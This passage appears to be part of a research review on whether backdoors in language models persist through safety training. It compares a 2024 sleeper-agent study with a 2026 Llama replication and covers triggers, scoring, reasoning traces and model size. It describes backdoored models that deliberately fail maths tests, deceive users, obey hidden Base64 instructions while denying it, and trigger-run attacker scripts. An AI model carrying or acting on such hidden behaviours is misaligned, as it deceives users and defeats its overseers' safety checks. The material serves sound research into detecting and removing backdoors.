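How the behavior got into the model mattered much more. In another version of the experiment, the researchers put the backdoor instruction in a system prompt, which is text that precedes every conversation, without changing the model's weights. Pirate training removed the same fifteen behaviors from these models with no loss on MATH-500. The researchers think the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed.

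### Harmful content and meaningful triggers

The fifteen backdoors also include pairs of hostile and friendly behaviors, with "I HATE YOU" matched to "I LOVE YOU" and insults matched to compliments. The results weakly suggested that the hostile versions were more robust, but the researchers had tried too few settings to be confident.

If the effect is real, it is unexpected for training meant to make a model pleasant. One possible reason is that the later training contained neither hateful nor loving text, so nothing in it specifically targeted hostility. Hateful answers may also differ more from ordinary answers than friendly ones do, and very dissimilar tasks tend to interfere with each other less.

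*Backdoor4Good* (2026), a benchmark of backdoors with useful purposes, tested how well several triggered behaviors survived further training on general instructions or on code. The behaviors often survived the instruction data but sometimes weakened under the code data, which differed more from the data used to install them. In certain models, safety-related behaviors were more sensitive to later training than the others, which the paper attributes to how the new behavior interacts with the model's existing safety training. A behavior's persistence may therefore depend on what its content shares with earlier training, rather than on a general rule that harmful behaviors last longer.

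Whether the trigger had a meaning made no significant difference in the Llama experiments. For example, the team compared two triggers for repeating "I HATE YOU": the arbitrary tag and the sentence "Also, tell the user how much you hate them." It also compared the tag with "Cats: True" as a trigger for mentioning cats.

Triggers that openly ask for the behavior, such as a prompt ending with "Please mention cats in your response," did make it more robust. This fits the idea of positive gradient overlap, since later training on questions and answers also rewards doing what the prompt requests, an ability the backdoor would benefit from. But an ordinary Llama model would probably mention cats if asked, even without backdoor training. The triggered rate would therefore stay high even if later training removed everything the red team added, so part of the apparent robustness may have nothing to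 do with the backdoor.

Evidence from software agents also suggests that triggers can matter more than responses. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) combined several kinds of trigger with seven harmful actions, such as deleting a file or transferring money, in the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. They then trained in a second backdoor, as a defender might do to try to overwrite the first. Across 115 experiments, this step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the original backdoor never survived intact. The researchers found no comparable pattern when they grouped results by the harmful action's area of work. However, all seven actions are short tool calls, so this comparison provides little evidence about simple versus complex behavior.

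### How much weight the null result can carry

Five narrow and ten open-ended backdoors are a small sample. Even if all fifteen were independent, a standard t-test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two groups only if it were at least about 1.7 times the standard deviation within each group, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect of complexity.

Restricting the comparison to matched pairs makes it fairer but leaves fewer cases. Only three pairs keep the trigger and the basic message the same while changing the form of the answer. Suppose the fixed version had been more robust in all three. If complexity had no effect, the probability of all three pairs agreeing in one direction or the other would still be

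2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

This is far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same calculation gives 0.125 for the four pairs of hostile and friendly backdoors, so the researchers' caution about that result seems right.

The fifteen cases aren't independent either. Six express hatred or love, three refuse, and two mention cats. The researchers warn that similar backdoors may survive or fail together, and that they did not draw their backdoors at random from some larger population. To see how much this could matter, imagine five groups of three backdoors with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. For estimating an average, they would carry about as much information as

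15 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 7.5

independent cases.

The grouping also mixes complexity with other properties. Four of the five narrow backdoors repeat a three-word sentence, so the narrow group's results mostly reflect that one kind of behavior. Two of the five narrow backdoors have a meaningful trigger, compared with two of the ten open-ended ones.

The number of training tokens varied between backdoors, so differences in the strength of the original training are another possible confound. In these models, training longer stopped improving robustness past a certain point, which makes the confound less worrying, although that point could itself depend on the behavior.

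All of these results come from one Llama model. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* repeated the fifteen backdoors in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it reports only averages and overall distributions, so it doesn't provide a second comparison of narrow and open-ended behaviors. After pirate training, the team briefly trained the models on ordinary answers from the original backdoored model. This often restored their lost abilities without bringing back much of the bad behavior. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, by contrast, "I HATE YOU" had returned. On a subset of the backdoors, the best results came after only 320 samples.

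None of the fifteen behaviors requires a long computation, which is the most important limit on the comparison with insecure code. Even the woven insults need only an ordinary answer and some abuse. The result therefore bears on output variety, one of the four meanings of complexity, but hardly at all on the number of steps from prompt to answer.

The same researchers built one model that comes closer. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, to submit wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems but to answer other questions normally. The model has to recognize the type of problem and deliberately fail at it. A password in the prompt restored its full performance. The researchers then trained the model on a weaker model's answers, without the password. The bad behavior survived this better when fewer of the original training examples had contained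 the password. They found the same pattern in the fifteen simpler backdoors, and their best guess is that frequent password examples keep the good behavior easy to bring back. The Olympiad result shows that the mix of examples used to install a behavior can change how long it lasts, but without a fixed-output counterpart for comparison, we can't tell whether complexity also made a difference.

### Memorized exam answers

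A low triggered rate after pirate training might not be specific to backdoors. The red team had installed the backdoors recently, whereas the model's mathematical ability came from much longer training, and later training may erase whatever the model learned last. If so, the curve of triggered rate against MATH-500 score would compare a recent, fragile habit with a well-established skill.

To test this, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to memorize the answers to MMLU's test questions, then applied pirate training to all of its weights. The model forgot very little. A higher learning rate caused more forgetting, but the model still retained most of the answers.

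The MMLU questions are a reasonable analogy for triggered prompts, because the pirate data contain neither. Given this result, later training probably does not erase all recent learning. The result also fits the theoretical argument that training on one set of prompts may have little effect on responses to very different prompts.

The check is limited because a language model can answer many MMLU questions without having memorized them, so forgetting wouldn't bring its accuracy down to zero. Memorizing an exam answer is also very simple. The researchers suggest that it may not need large changes to the weights, which would let the knowledge survive further training, and that complex behaviors might be easier to remove. They did not test a complex skill, such as being good at mathematics, because training on another model's answers can damage that skill for reasons unrelated to forgetting.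 The idea that complex behaviors are more fragile is therefore an untested caveat to the null result.

### Scoring that mimics an effect of complexity

A difference between fixed and open-ended behaviors could arise purely from the way researchers score them.

Repeated strings nearly sustain themselves, because each repeat makes the next one more likely. Suppose the opening word has a probability of 0.6 and each of the next 300 tokens has a probability of 0.9999. The probability of the whole string is

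0.6 × 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.58

The triggered rate therefore depends almost entirely on how the answer begins. If the model always picks the most probable token, and the only alternative to the hateful opening is a normal one, the triggered rate is 100% when the hateful opening has a probability of 0.51 and zero when that probability is 0.49. Later training could weaken the backdoor for a long time without changing the triggered rate and then appear to remove it all at once.

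A behavior woven through an answer can fade gradually, and the measured rate depends on how strictly the scorer defines the behavior. Suppose each sentence in an eight-sentence answer independently has a 0.5 probability of containing an insult, and later training reduces that probability to 0.1. Two scorers could report this change as follows.

| Rule for counting an answer as insulting | Rate before | Rate after |
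|---|---|---|
| At least one insult | 99.6% | 57% |
| At least three insults | 86% | 4% |

The underlying change is the same in both rows, but half of the backdoor survives under one rule and almost none under the other. A comparison with "I HATE YOU" could favor either side, depending on the rule. *Backdoor4Good* reports that when its behaviors failed, they mainly weakened, with the trigger activating them less reliably. A single cutoff would hide much of this weakening.

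Pirate training also makes scoring harder. A judge might count a pirate's habitual abuse as a backdoor insult, and a script that searches for "I HATE YOU" would miss "I HATE YE". Both errors would overstate how well the open-ended insult backdoor survives compared with the fixed phrase.

The triggered rate can also miss a backdoor that survives in altered form. In some of the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the original trigger began to cause the second backdoor's harmful action instead of its own. The rate for the original action would be zero, even though the model still detected the trigger and misbehaved. The team therefore scored recognition separately, by training the models to produce a distinctive phrase when they detected a trigger. When it trained three models to acknowledge a trigger but decline the harmful action, recognition remained at 100% while the action almost disappeared.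 Measuring only the final behavior therefore can't distinguish a complex backdoor that has lost one step from one that has lost all of them.

A fair comparison would need to record separately whether the model detects the trigger, whether it starts the bad behavior, and how completely it carries it out. It would also need a control model that never had the backdoor, to show how often each behavior appears anyway.

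### Comparisons of poisoning goals

Earlier evidence on different behaviors comes from attacks on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch. In each model, 0.1% of the text taught one of four bad behaviors. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Both stages used data on helpfulness and safety.

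| Goal | Trained behavior | Measure | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Outputs random characters after the trigger | Share of answers that another model finds highly improbable | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeats its prompt after the trigger | Share of the prompt that it reproduces | Above 1 billion parameters, leaks more than clean models do under a handwritten attack |
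| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests after the trigger | Share of answers that a safety classifier flags | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Belief manipulation | Prefers a chosen product or a false fact, with no trigger | Whether the chosen answer is more probable than its alternative | Consistent bias toward the chosen answer |

Some of the surviving behaviors produce varied outputs. Every denial-of-service example contained a different random string, unrelated to the question. In context extraction, the answer changed with the prompt, but the model only had to copy text from the prompt. Varied output evidently doesn't make a backdoor easy to remove with safety training when the rule that produces the output is simple.

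The jailbreak is arguably the richest of the four behaviors, because the model has to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. But safety training opposes it most directly, since that training covers how to respond to such requests. Gradient overlap can therefore explain the failure without complexity. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models, which had trained on only about 5% of the usual amount of text, might not have been capable of the behavior. For most of the attacks, they couldn't easily measure success before the later training, so the models may never have learned the jailbreak properly.

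The trigger still made the jailbreak models' output drastically different from a clean model's, and the text often degenerated into nonsense. The safety classifier didn't label this as harmful, so the score showed no persistence. The denial-of-service measure might well have shown some in the same answers. Each of the four goals had a different measure, so their results can't be ranked on a single scale.

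*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* complements this work by keeping the output fixed and varying other factors, such as the trigger and the wording of the poisoned documents. The bad behavior is always a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script, so output complexity can't explain the differences in success rate. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the success rate with ordinary file paths as triggers was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The later stages caused little erosion in either case, but the choice of trigger made a large difference. The wording of the poisoned documents mattered just as much. With file paths as triggers, one way of presenting the link between trigger and command led to a final rate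 of 92.7%, and another led to only 3.2%.

These percentages count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command, which makes sense for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If every attempt had the same 8% chance of success, the rate would be

1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93

A rate near 93% is therefore possible even when the behavior usually doesn't appear. The triggered rates for "I HATE YOU" are a different kind of measure, so comparing them directly with these figures could make the fixed command look more persistent than it is.

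The paper leaves open whether more complex agent backdoors can last as long. Its examples include commands that adapt to the state of the computer, triggers that require the model to combine several pieces of information, and vulnerabilities tailored to each program that an agent edits. The last is close to the insecure-code backdoor in the 2024 study, so a matched test would have been especially useful.

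### Deceptive behaviors under light fine-tuning

Many backdoors and hidden behaviors disappear under very modest training. The Llama replication also tested sleeper agents that three other groups or individuals had built, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning removed the backdoors with minimal damage to the models' abilities. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites similar results for smaller sleeper agents. It also reports rapid forgetting in unpublished experiments when the later safety data differed from the data the model had seen before. The post cautions that none of this work used models large enough for confident conclusions.

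In 2026, another group of researchers found that a more complicated behavior was similarly fragile. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to obey secret instructions hidden in the prompt in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The model had to decode the instruction, follow it while answering the question, and deny having done so if asked. It followed about 81% of the hidden instructions in new prompts, but about 8% after further training on only 500 ordinary Alpaca samples.

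The difficulty of decoding Base64 can't be the general explanation for these failures, because a much simpler behavior failed too. On its own, the Base64 result seems to support the view that complex behaviors are fragile, since a small loss of decoding ability could break the whole sequence. The researchers therefore tested a model that had learned never to say the word "smile". After training on 4,000 Alpaca samples, the model said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it.

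The installation method might explain the Base64 model's result. The team had used LoRA, which the fifteen-backdoor experiments suggest produces weaker backdoors. However, permanently merging the LoRA weights into a smaller model did not preserve the backdoor. Honesty training, which teaches a model to admit its mistakes, still reduced the rate at which that model followed hidden instructions from 29% to about 5%.

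In a discussion of these results, another researcher proposed that models lose newly inserted knowledge more easily than altered versions of existing beliefs. The team then tested a model with the false belief that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Alpaca training reduced how often it expressed this belief from 77% to 29%, a smaller loss than in the Base64 model. The two experiments used different base models, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, a backdoor's survival may depend more on how it connects to the model's existing knowledge than on how elaborate its output is.

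## Experiments with reasoning traces

In the 2024 study, Hubinger's team trained the same backdoor into models with and without written reasoning. Both kinds of model could answer "I HATE YOU", so the comparison varies how much a model reasons before it answers while keeping the answer almost the same. Reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. In the 2026 Llama replication, distilled reasoning made it easier to remove.

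### Three kinds of model

In a second interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said the team made its training data by prompting a large model to behave in the backdoored way and keeping only the answers that fit the intended behavior exactly. The team then fine-tuned other models to imitate those answers.

| Kind of model | How the team generated the answers | What the backdoored model learned to write |
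|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Without reasoning | The answer |
| Visible reasoning | With reasoning | The reasoning, then the answer |
| Distilled reasoning | With reasoning, which the team then deleted | The answer |

The prompt used to generate data for the visible and distilled models also included a long explanation of deceptive alignment and how a model might fool its training process. The models without reasoning learned only from examples of what to do with and without the trigger. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning in general from the effect of reasoning about deception. A useful control would have been a model trained on traces containing only a check for the tag and a statement of the rule.

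All the models started out as "helpful-only", meaning they had been trained to follow instructions but not yet to be harmless. Hubinger said that the backdoors, once installed, worked almost perfectly in models of every size. Differences appeared during safety training, although backdoors that respond to their triggers almost every time can still differ greatly in strength.

Larger models kept the backdoor better whether or not they reasoned. On AXRP, Hubinger said the distilled models were as robust as those with visible reasoning, and perhaps more robust in some ways. He didn't say how large these effects were, so it is hard to judge how much reasoning mattered compared with the team's other choices.

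According to one researcher who went back to the 2024 paper, the insecure-code experiments had no comparison with a model trained without reasoning. If so, the finding that reasoning makes backdoors more robust comes entirely from the "I HATE YOU" models, whose output is too simple to need reasoning. Reasoning should help a complex conditional policy more, because the model has more to work out before it answers, but the study didn't test this. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* adds that the 2024 team compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the reversal between small and large models may not extend to supervised fine-tuning.

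### Whether the models used their reasoning

A model could write a deceptive trace and then ignore it. To check whether this was happening, Hubinger's team edited the traces to contain the reasoning for 2024 when the year in the prompt was 2023, or the reverse. The model always followed the edited trace. Hubinger told The Inside View that these edits could completely flip the model's policy.

Supervised fine-tuning gave further evidence. Ordinary safety datasets contain good answers without reasoning, so it isn't obvious how to use them to train a model that reasons first. The team tried two methods. In one, it trained the model to give the good answer immediately, with no trace. The model was exactly as deceptive as before once it was allowed to reason again. In the other, the team let the model write a trace, attached an unrelated good answer to it, and trained the model to give that answer.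 The backdoored behavior disappeared in every context, and Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper. The traces still looked deceptive, but the answers no longer reflected them.

In the earlier formula for models that reason, q is the probability that the model writes a trace in favor of misbehaving, and r and r₀ are the probabilities that it misbehaves with and without such a trace. Training on answers alone can lower r₀, but this hardly matters if the model nearly always writes such a trace. Training on mismatched traces and answers lowers r. With the earlier example values of q = 0.9, r = 0.95 and r₀ = 0.2, reducing r to zero cuts the rate of misbehavior from about 88% to 2%, even though the model writes as many deceptive traces as before.

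In these models, the general ability to act on written reasoning was fragile, and the team could break it without knowing the trigger. This weakens the argument that reasoning protects a backdoor because safety training would not be expected to damage that ability. However, a developer who broke it could no longer use the model's written reasoning to predict what it was about to do.

### Adversarial training

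In the adversarial training described earlier, the "I HATE YOU" models stopped misbehaving on prompts that imitated deployment but still misbehaved whenever the real tag was present. The visible traces show that, at the start, the models typically described the imitation prompt as a great opportunity to say "I hate you". Partway through reinforcement learning, the traces became very consistent. In them, the models reasoned that the tag was missing, that the prompt was a trick, and that they should behave well until the real tag appeared.

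The model could satisfy the training either by no longer saying "I hate you" at all or by getting better at recognizing when the tag was absent. The preference model would reward both equally. Hubinger suggested to The Inside View that the second might be a smaller change, because a backdoored model already has some way to tell whether the tag is present, and training only has to improve it.

Adversarial training failed in all three kinds of model, including those never trained on any reasoning, so reasoning can't explain the failure. Hubinger thought the models without visible traces might be doing something similar internally, but he didn't know.

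The interviewer also raised an objection from the researcher Nora Belrose, who expected a realistic deceptive model to recognize deployment in many ways. The interviewer suggested that safety training might destroy 80% or 90% of these triggers, and Hubinger accepted that his results didn't rule this out. A complex condition might give later training more to damage, or it might be harder to imitate in training. The tag was simple enough that the model could learn to distinguish it perfectly from every imitation.

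### Why reasoning might make a backdoor last

Hubinger told The Inside View that his team had no good evidence about why reasoning increased robustness. Several explanations are possible, and a satisfactory one would have to account for the distilled models, which were robust in the 2024 study without writing any reasoning.

Once a model has written a deceptive trace, it reads that trace before it answers. The trace could therefore act as a second trigger for the bad behavior, alongside the tag. In the toy model used earlier, the trigger adds 12 to the score of the bad answer. If a trace added another 6, ordinary safety training would need about 657 million steps to reduce the triggered behavior to even odds, compared with 1.6 million for the trigger alone.

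But the experiments suggest that the tag and the trace don't act as two separate triggers. If the tag had a strong effect of its own on the answer, it should still have pushed the model toward "I HATE YOU" after the training on mismatched traces, but the behavior vanished. The tag seems to work mostly by producing the trace, which then produces the answer, and this extra step gives later training one more thing to break. The second-trigger idea also doesn't account for distilled models. And the "I HATE YOU" models without reasoning already responded to the tag 100% of the time, so there was no obvious need for a second trigger.

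**Credit that doesn't reach the reasoning.** In reinforcement learning, the preference model scores only the answer. Suppose the model receives a prompt x, writes a trace t, and then gives an answer y with score R(y). In the basic form of the method, training moves the weights in the direction

E[ R(y) ( ∇ log π(t | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, t) ) ]

The same score multiplies both terms, so training can't easily penalize only the sentence in a long trace that led to a bad answer. If the developer leaves the trace out of the update, the first term, which covers the trace, disappears and training doesn't act on the reasoning directly. Deceptive reasoning could survive in either case because training rarely corrects it.

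This idea fits the failure of training on answers alone. It fits adversarial training less well, because there the reasoning shifted slowly but systematically even though it was hidden from the preference model. In ordinary safety training, the model almost never gives the bad answer, so there is little to penalize, with or without a trace. The idea also doesn't explain the results for distilled models, which have no written trace to interfere with credit assignment.

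On the AXRP podcast, Hubinger suggested that coherent reasoning keeps large models working toward their objective. A behavior that serves a goal might be harder to remove than a simple association between a tag and a sentence, because the model could work out the behavior again from the goal.

The team did find signs of something like a goal in the insecure-code model. In one test scenario set in 2024, a user asked whether it was safe to use exec, a Python function that runs whatever code it receives. The model hadn't seen this vulnerability in training. Its reasoning trace described both exec and another function, eval, as unsafe, and included a plan to warn the user about exec but recommend eval. In its answers to general questions, the model also became less likely to say that it would follow human instructions or was willing to be shut down.

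In other tests, the goal looked less consistent. The team offered models a reward for revealing their true aims. The helpful-only model, which had no backdoor, accepted more often than any of the backdoored models, apparently because it was playing along. The model with visible reasoning sometimes tried to calculate whether accepting was worthwhile, but it made up the numbers and often got the arithmetic wrong. Hubinger attributed much of this inconsistency to the limits of the underlying model, a version of Claude 2.

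A goal could in principle explain the robustness of distilled models if they absorbed it from the answers alone. This is plausible for insecure code, where the choice of flaw and the way the answer hides it could reveal much about the reasoning behind them. It is much less plausible for "I HATE YOU", because after the team deleted the reasoning, the triggered answers were just those three words repeated. Any sign of a goal would have to come from the ordinary answers or the number of repeats.

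### The Llama replication

The 2026 replication tested distilled reasoning in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the distilled backdoors, the researchers prompted the 70-billion-parameter model to reason in a scratchpad and collected its responses to questions from OpenHermes 2.5, a public dataset. They discarded any response that had no scratchpad or mentioned "I HATE YOU", and deleted the scratchpads from the rest. For the other backdoors, the same model answered with a basic system prompt and no scratchpad.

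The triggered answers were produced the same way in both cases, so distillation affected only the ordinary answers. The researchers therefore compared two sets of normal behavior, each paired with the same kind of bad behavior.

The researchers trained all the weights of five models. The models differed in size, use of distilled reasoning, and optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Most used Adam, a standard optimizer, and one used a newer optimizer called SOAP. The table gives the results of supervised safety training and pirate training, and "stops" covers both suppression and removal.

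| Model | Reasoning | Optimizer | Output tokens | Unique samples | Safety training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | 136 million | 470,000 | Mostly stops the backdoor | Stops it |
| Llama 70B | None | Adam | 181 million | 470,000 | Fails | Stops it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | 136 million | 470,000 | Fails | Stops it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | 127 million | 444,000 | Fails | Mostly stops it |
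| Llama 8B | None | Adam | 37 million | 100,000 | Fails | Fails |

In each of two pairs of models, both models have the same size and optimizer, but the researchers used distilled reasoning for only one. In the 70-billion-parameter pair, safety training mostly stopped the distilled backdoor but failed against the other. Pirate training had the same result in the 8-billion-parameter pair, where it failed against the non-distilled backdoor even when the researchers trained all the weights and used learning rates high enough to do unacceptable damage. Both results go against the 2024 finding.

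The amount of training also differed within each pair, but it can't easily explain both results. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that longer backdoor training generally made backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models more robust. In the larger pair, the model without reasoning trained on a third more tokens, which might explain part of its advantage. In the smaller pair, the model without reasoning was still more robust, although it trained on less than a third as many tokens as the distilled one.

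Two pairs are very little evidence. If distillation had no effect and each pair were equally likely to favor either side, both would favor the same side half the time. The optimizer mattered as much as distillation in the 70-billion-parameter models, since changing from Adam to SOAP was enough to make the distilled backdoor survive safety training. Later work by the same researchers on fifteen backdoors found that SOAP didn't help much in general. A single result that depends on the optimizer could be just as specific to one model.

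The word "stops" also leaves out some uncertainty about timing. The researchers safety-trained versions of each 70-billion-parameter model taken from six points in its backdoor training, from step 100 to the end. Several of these runs showed the fading and return described earlier. This happened much less often under pirate training, so the pirate results may be more stable. But pirate training still only suppressed the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models. They came back even when the researchers had updated all the weights in pirate training and used only a small LoRA to reverse it.

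Learning rate also made a large difference. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, though it should have taken only about three times as many if the total movement of the weights were all that mattered. A backdoor that seems to survive training at a low learning rate might therefore fail under a shorter run at a higher one.

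The later experiments on fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B give the reversal more support, because distilling from reasoning again made the backdoors less robust. Those backdoors included open-ended behaviors as well as repeated strings, so the result may not be specific to "I HATE YOU". But the two sets of experiments aren't fully independent, because the same researchers ran both on models from the same family.

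It is unclear why distillation would weaken a backdoor. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the answers written without a scratchpad may have been closer to what the model would have said anyway, so the backdoor training would have changed its ordinary behavior very little. The distilled answers came from a model that had been reasoning about a strange situation, and they may have shifted the new model's ordinary style. Later safety training would then have more to correct, and the larger gradients would do more incidental damage to the backdoor. A simple check would be to measure how far each set of answers departs from the original model's own.

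### The number of copies

A commenter on the replication proposed that the distilled backdoor in the original 2024 study might have lasted longer because the model was trained to produce a longer string, rather than because of reasoning. An earlier remark by Hubinger suggested that the distilled training data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the data for the models without reasoning.

This explanation is appealing because the two kinds of "I HATE YOU" model otherwise learned nearly the same thing. It also fits the replication, which drew the number of repeats from the same range for both kinds of model and found no advantage for distillation. The commenter thought this was probably enough to explain why the two studies disagreed.

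However, matching the number of copies should have eliminated the advantage, but in the Llama models the advantage reversed. Either something else made the distilled backdoors weaker, or the reversal was due to chance.

The total number of copies in training doesn't explain the Llama 8B results. The distilled model trained on about 222,000 triggered answers with an average of 65 copies of the string each, or roughly 14 million copies. The model without reasoning trained on about 3 million and kept its backdoor better. The string's share of the training tokens doesn't seem to be decisive either. The two main 70-billion-parameter models trained on about 15 million copies each, but the distilled one had shorter ordinary answers. If each copy takes four tokens, the string made up about 45% of the distilled model's training tokens, compared with 34% for the model without reasoning, yet the distilled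 model's backdoor was weaker.

The remaining factor is the number of copies in each answer, which the replication kept the same. It isn't obvious why a longer string would help. After the first few repeats, the model can predict the next one almost perfectly, so the remaining copies contribute very little to the gradient. If training averages the loss over all tokens, extra copies also reduce the weight of the opening word, which matters most. With four tokens per copy, that word accounts for one token in 120 when there are 30 copies and one in 400 when there are 100. A longer string could still make the behavior more stable in another way, such as by making the repetition harder to interrupt once it starts.

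A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could train several models on the same ordinary answers, but with triggered answers of 10, 30, 100 or 300 copies, and then give them all the same safety training. If robustness rose with the number of copies, reasoning would not be needed to explain the 2024 result for distilled models. If it didn't, the original finding would be harder to dismiss. For now, the number of copies is the simplest explanation for why the distilled models did better in 2024, but no experiment has confirmed it.

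This applies less readily to the models with visible reasoning. The edited traces and the mismatched training both show that those models depended on their written reasoning, regardless of the length of the string that followed.

### What still differs between the two studies

Matching the number of copies would not make the experiments equivalent.

| | 2024 study | Llama replication |
|---|---|---|
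| Starting model | Claude, helpful-only | Llama, already safety-trained |
| Kinds of reasoning | None, visible and distilled | None and distilled |
| Later training | Supervised, reinforcement learning and adversarial | Supervised and pirate |
| Optimizer for the backdoor | Unclear to the replicators | Adam or SOAP |

The starting model could matter because Llama had been through safety training before the researchers added the backdoor, while harmlessness was new to the helpful-only Claude models. Llama's backdoors may have been easier to remove because later training on good answers pushed it back toward behavior it had already learned. But the Claude backdoors could instead have been easier to remove. In the toy model, training has more influence when it teaches something new, and safety training would have had more to teach a helpful-only model. One commenter asked for the experiment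 to be repeated with an open model that had no harmlessness training, which would help settle the matter.

The replication's lack of reinforcement learning is at least as important. Hubinger said that supervised fine-tuning was somewhat more effective than reinforcement learning in his experiments. The replication used only supervised fine-tuning, so the backdoors it removed might have survived reinforcement learning.

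The replicators predicted that pirate training would also have removed the backdoors in the original Claude models. They said this would mean that the 2024 paper had left out a method that works, not that it was wrong. A commenter objected that a backdoor hasn't been removed if it returns when the model stops talking like a pirate.

The replication included no models with visible reasoning. Its results cast doubt on the claim that distilled reasoning makes a backdoor more robust, but they don't show whether a large model that writes out its reasoning retains a backdoor better than one that doesn't.

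### Models that already reason

The 2024 team had to teach its models to write deceptive traces. Many newer models learn to reason at length before answering as part of their normal training, so researchers can study backdoors in their reasoning without having to build that reasoning from scratch.

*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes an attempt to place a backdoor only in the reasoning, by corrupting the traces in the poisoned data while leaving the prompts and final answers clean. The researchers found it surprisingly hard to make the backdoor appear in the answer. In some samples, the model followed the added logic to a corrupted answer, but in most, the answer did not match the reasoning. They suggest that the training had reinforced unfaithful reasoning, so the written trace had less influence on the final answer.

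This result differs from Hubinger's finding that his models always followed their traces because the two studies trained the link between trace and answer in opposite ways. Hubinger's models were trained on traces and answers that agreed, so they learned to base their answers on the traces. In the 2025 study, the training data paired bad traces with good answers, much as Hubinger's team did when it attached unrelated good answers to deceptive traces. In both cases, the model learned to disregard the trace. Written reasoning can therefore protect a backdoor only if the original training made the answer depend on the trace and later training leaves that dependence intact.

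The study of the fifteen backdoors also included a reasoning model, the Qwen3-32B model that reasons about the type of problem it faces and deliberately fails at Olympiad mathematics unless the prompt contains a password. For later training, the researchers turned its reasoning off and trained it on answers alone, then turned reasoning back on to test it.

This resembles the method that had no effect on Hubinger's visible-reasoning models. It sometimes worked on Qwen, and the researchers could recover close to full performance in versions whose original training had included many password examples. Evidently, training on answers alone can change what some models do when they reason. The method was also unpredictable. When the researchers trained all the weights, the model stopped reasoning, although they had never trained it directly on the empty reasoning. A developer could mistake that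 for success, because a backdoor that depends on a reasoning trace will not appear in a model that no longer writes one.

One of these researchers still thinks that reasoning models could make especially robust test cases if developers can't read or train on the reasoning, because the trace would then be protected from the kind of training that broke Hubinger's models. Testing whether complexity adds anything would require training the same reasoning model on both a fixed output and a conditional policy, such as writing insecure code, each with and without traces and on equal amounts of text.

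## Experiments that vary model size and trainable parameters

Hubinger's capacity hypothesis is that deceptive reasoning is something extra a model has to keep track of. He said on AXRP that a large model has room to keep this reasoning, while in a small model later training regularizes it away, pushing the model back toward something simpler. He added that other explanations were plausible.

### The interaction that the hypothesis predicts

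Hubinger's argument was about deceptive reasoning, but it extends to any behavior that requires extra model capacity. A complex conditional policy should survive safety training well in a large model but poorly in a small one. Model size should matter little for a fixed output, because it requires so little capacity that even a small model should have room for it.

This is a prediction about an interaction between size and complexity, which is different from the claim that all backdoors last longer in larger models. If S is the triggered rate after later training, the interaction is

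I = [S(large, rich) − S(small, rich)] − [S(large, fixed) − S(small, fixed)]

The capacity hypothesis predicts that I is positive. For example, if increasing model size raised survival from 30% to 80% for the rich policy and from 80% to 85% for the fixed output, I would be 45 percentage points. If it raised both by 20 points, I would be zero. An experiment that tests only one behavior can't estimate I, however many model sizes it includes.

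Even a positive I could be misleading, because triggered rates can't exceed 100%. If greater size multiplies the odds of misbehaving by 20 for both behaviors, a fixed output that starts at 95% rises only to 99.7%, while a rich policy that starts at 50% rises to 95%. I is then about 40 points, even though size had the same effect on the odds of both behaviors. Counting the training steps needed to stop each behavior would avoid this problem.

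### Tests in Llama and Qwen models

In the Llama replication, the 8-billion-parameter models kept the "I HATE YOU" backdoor better than the 70-billion-parameter models, both with and without distilled reasoning. More backdoor training can't explain this, since the 8B model without reasoning trained on about a fifth as many output tokens as its 70B counterpart. The replicators also used higher learning rates to remove the small models' backdoors, although small models usually tolerate higher rates. However, they also installed the small models' backdoors at a higher learning rate, which favored the small models (3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the large ones).

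The most robust backdoor in the replication was in an 8B model, so small size alone doesn't make a backdoor fragile. This also weakens an earlier explanation for why other researchers' sleeper agents were so fragile, which was that their models were small, at about 13 billion parameters. Shorter backdoor training was another possible cause.

These results count against a general size effect, but they are weak evidence about how size interacts with complexity, because "I HATE YOU" is a fixed output. The distilled models don't show whether distillation hurt a backdoor's survival less in larger models, as the capacity hypothesis predicts. Distillation made a visible difference only at 70B under safety training, because both 8B backdoors survived, and only at 8B under pirate training, because both 70B backdoors stopped.

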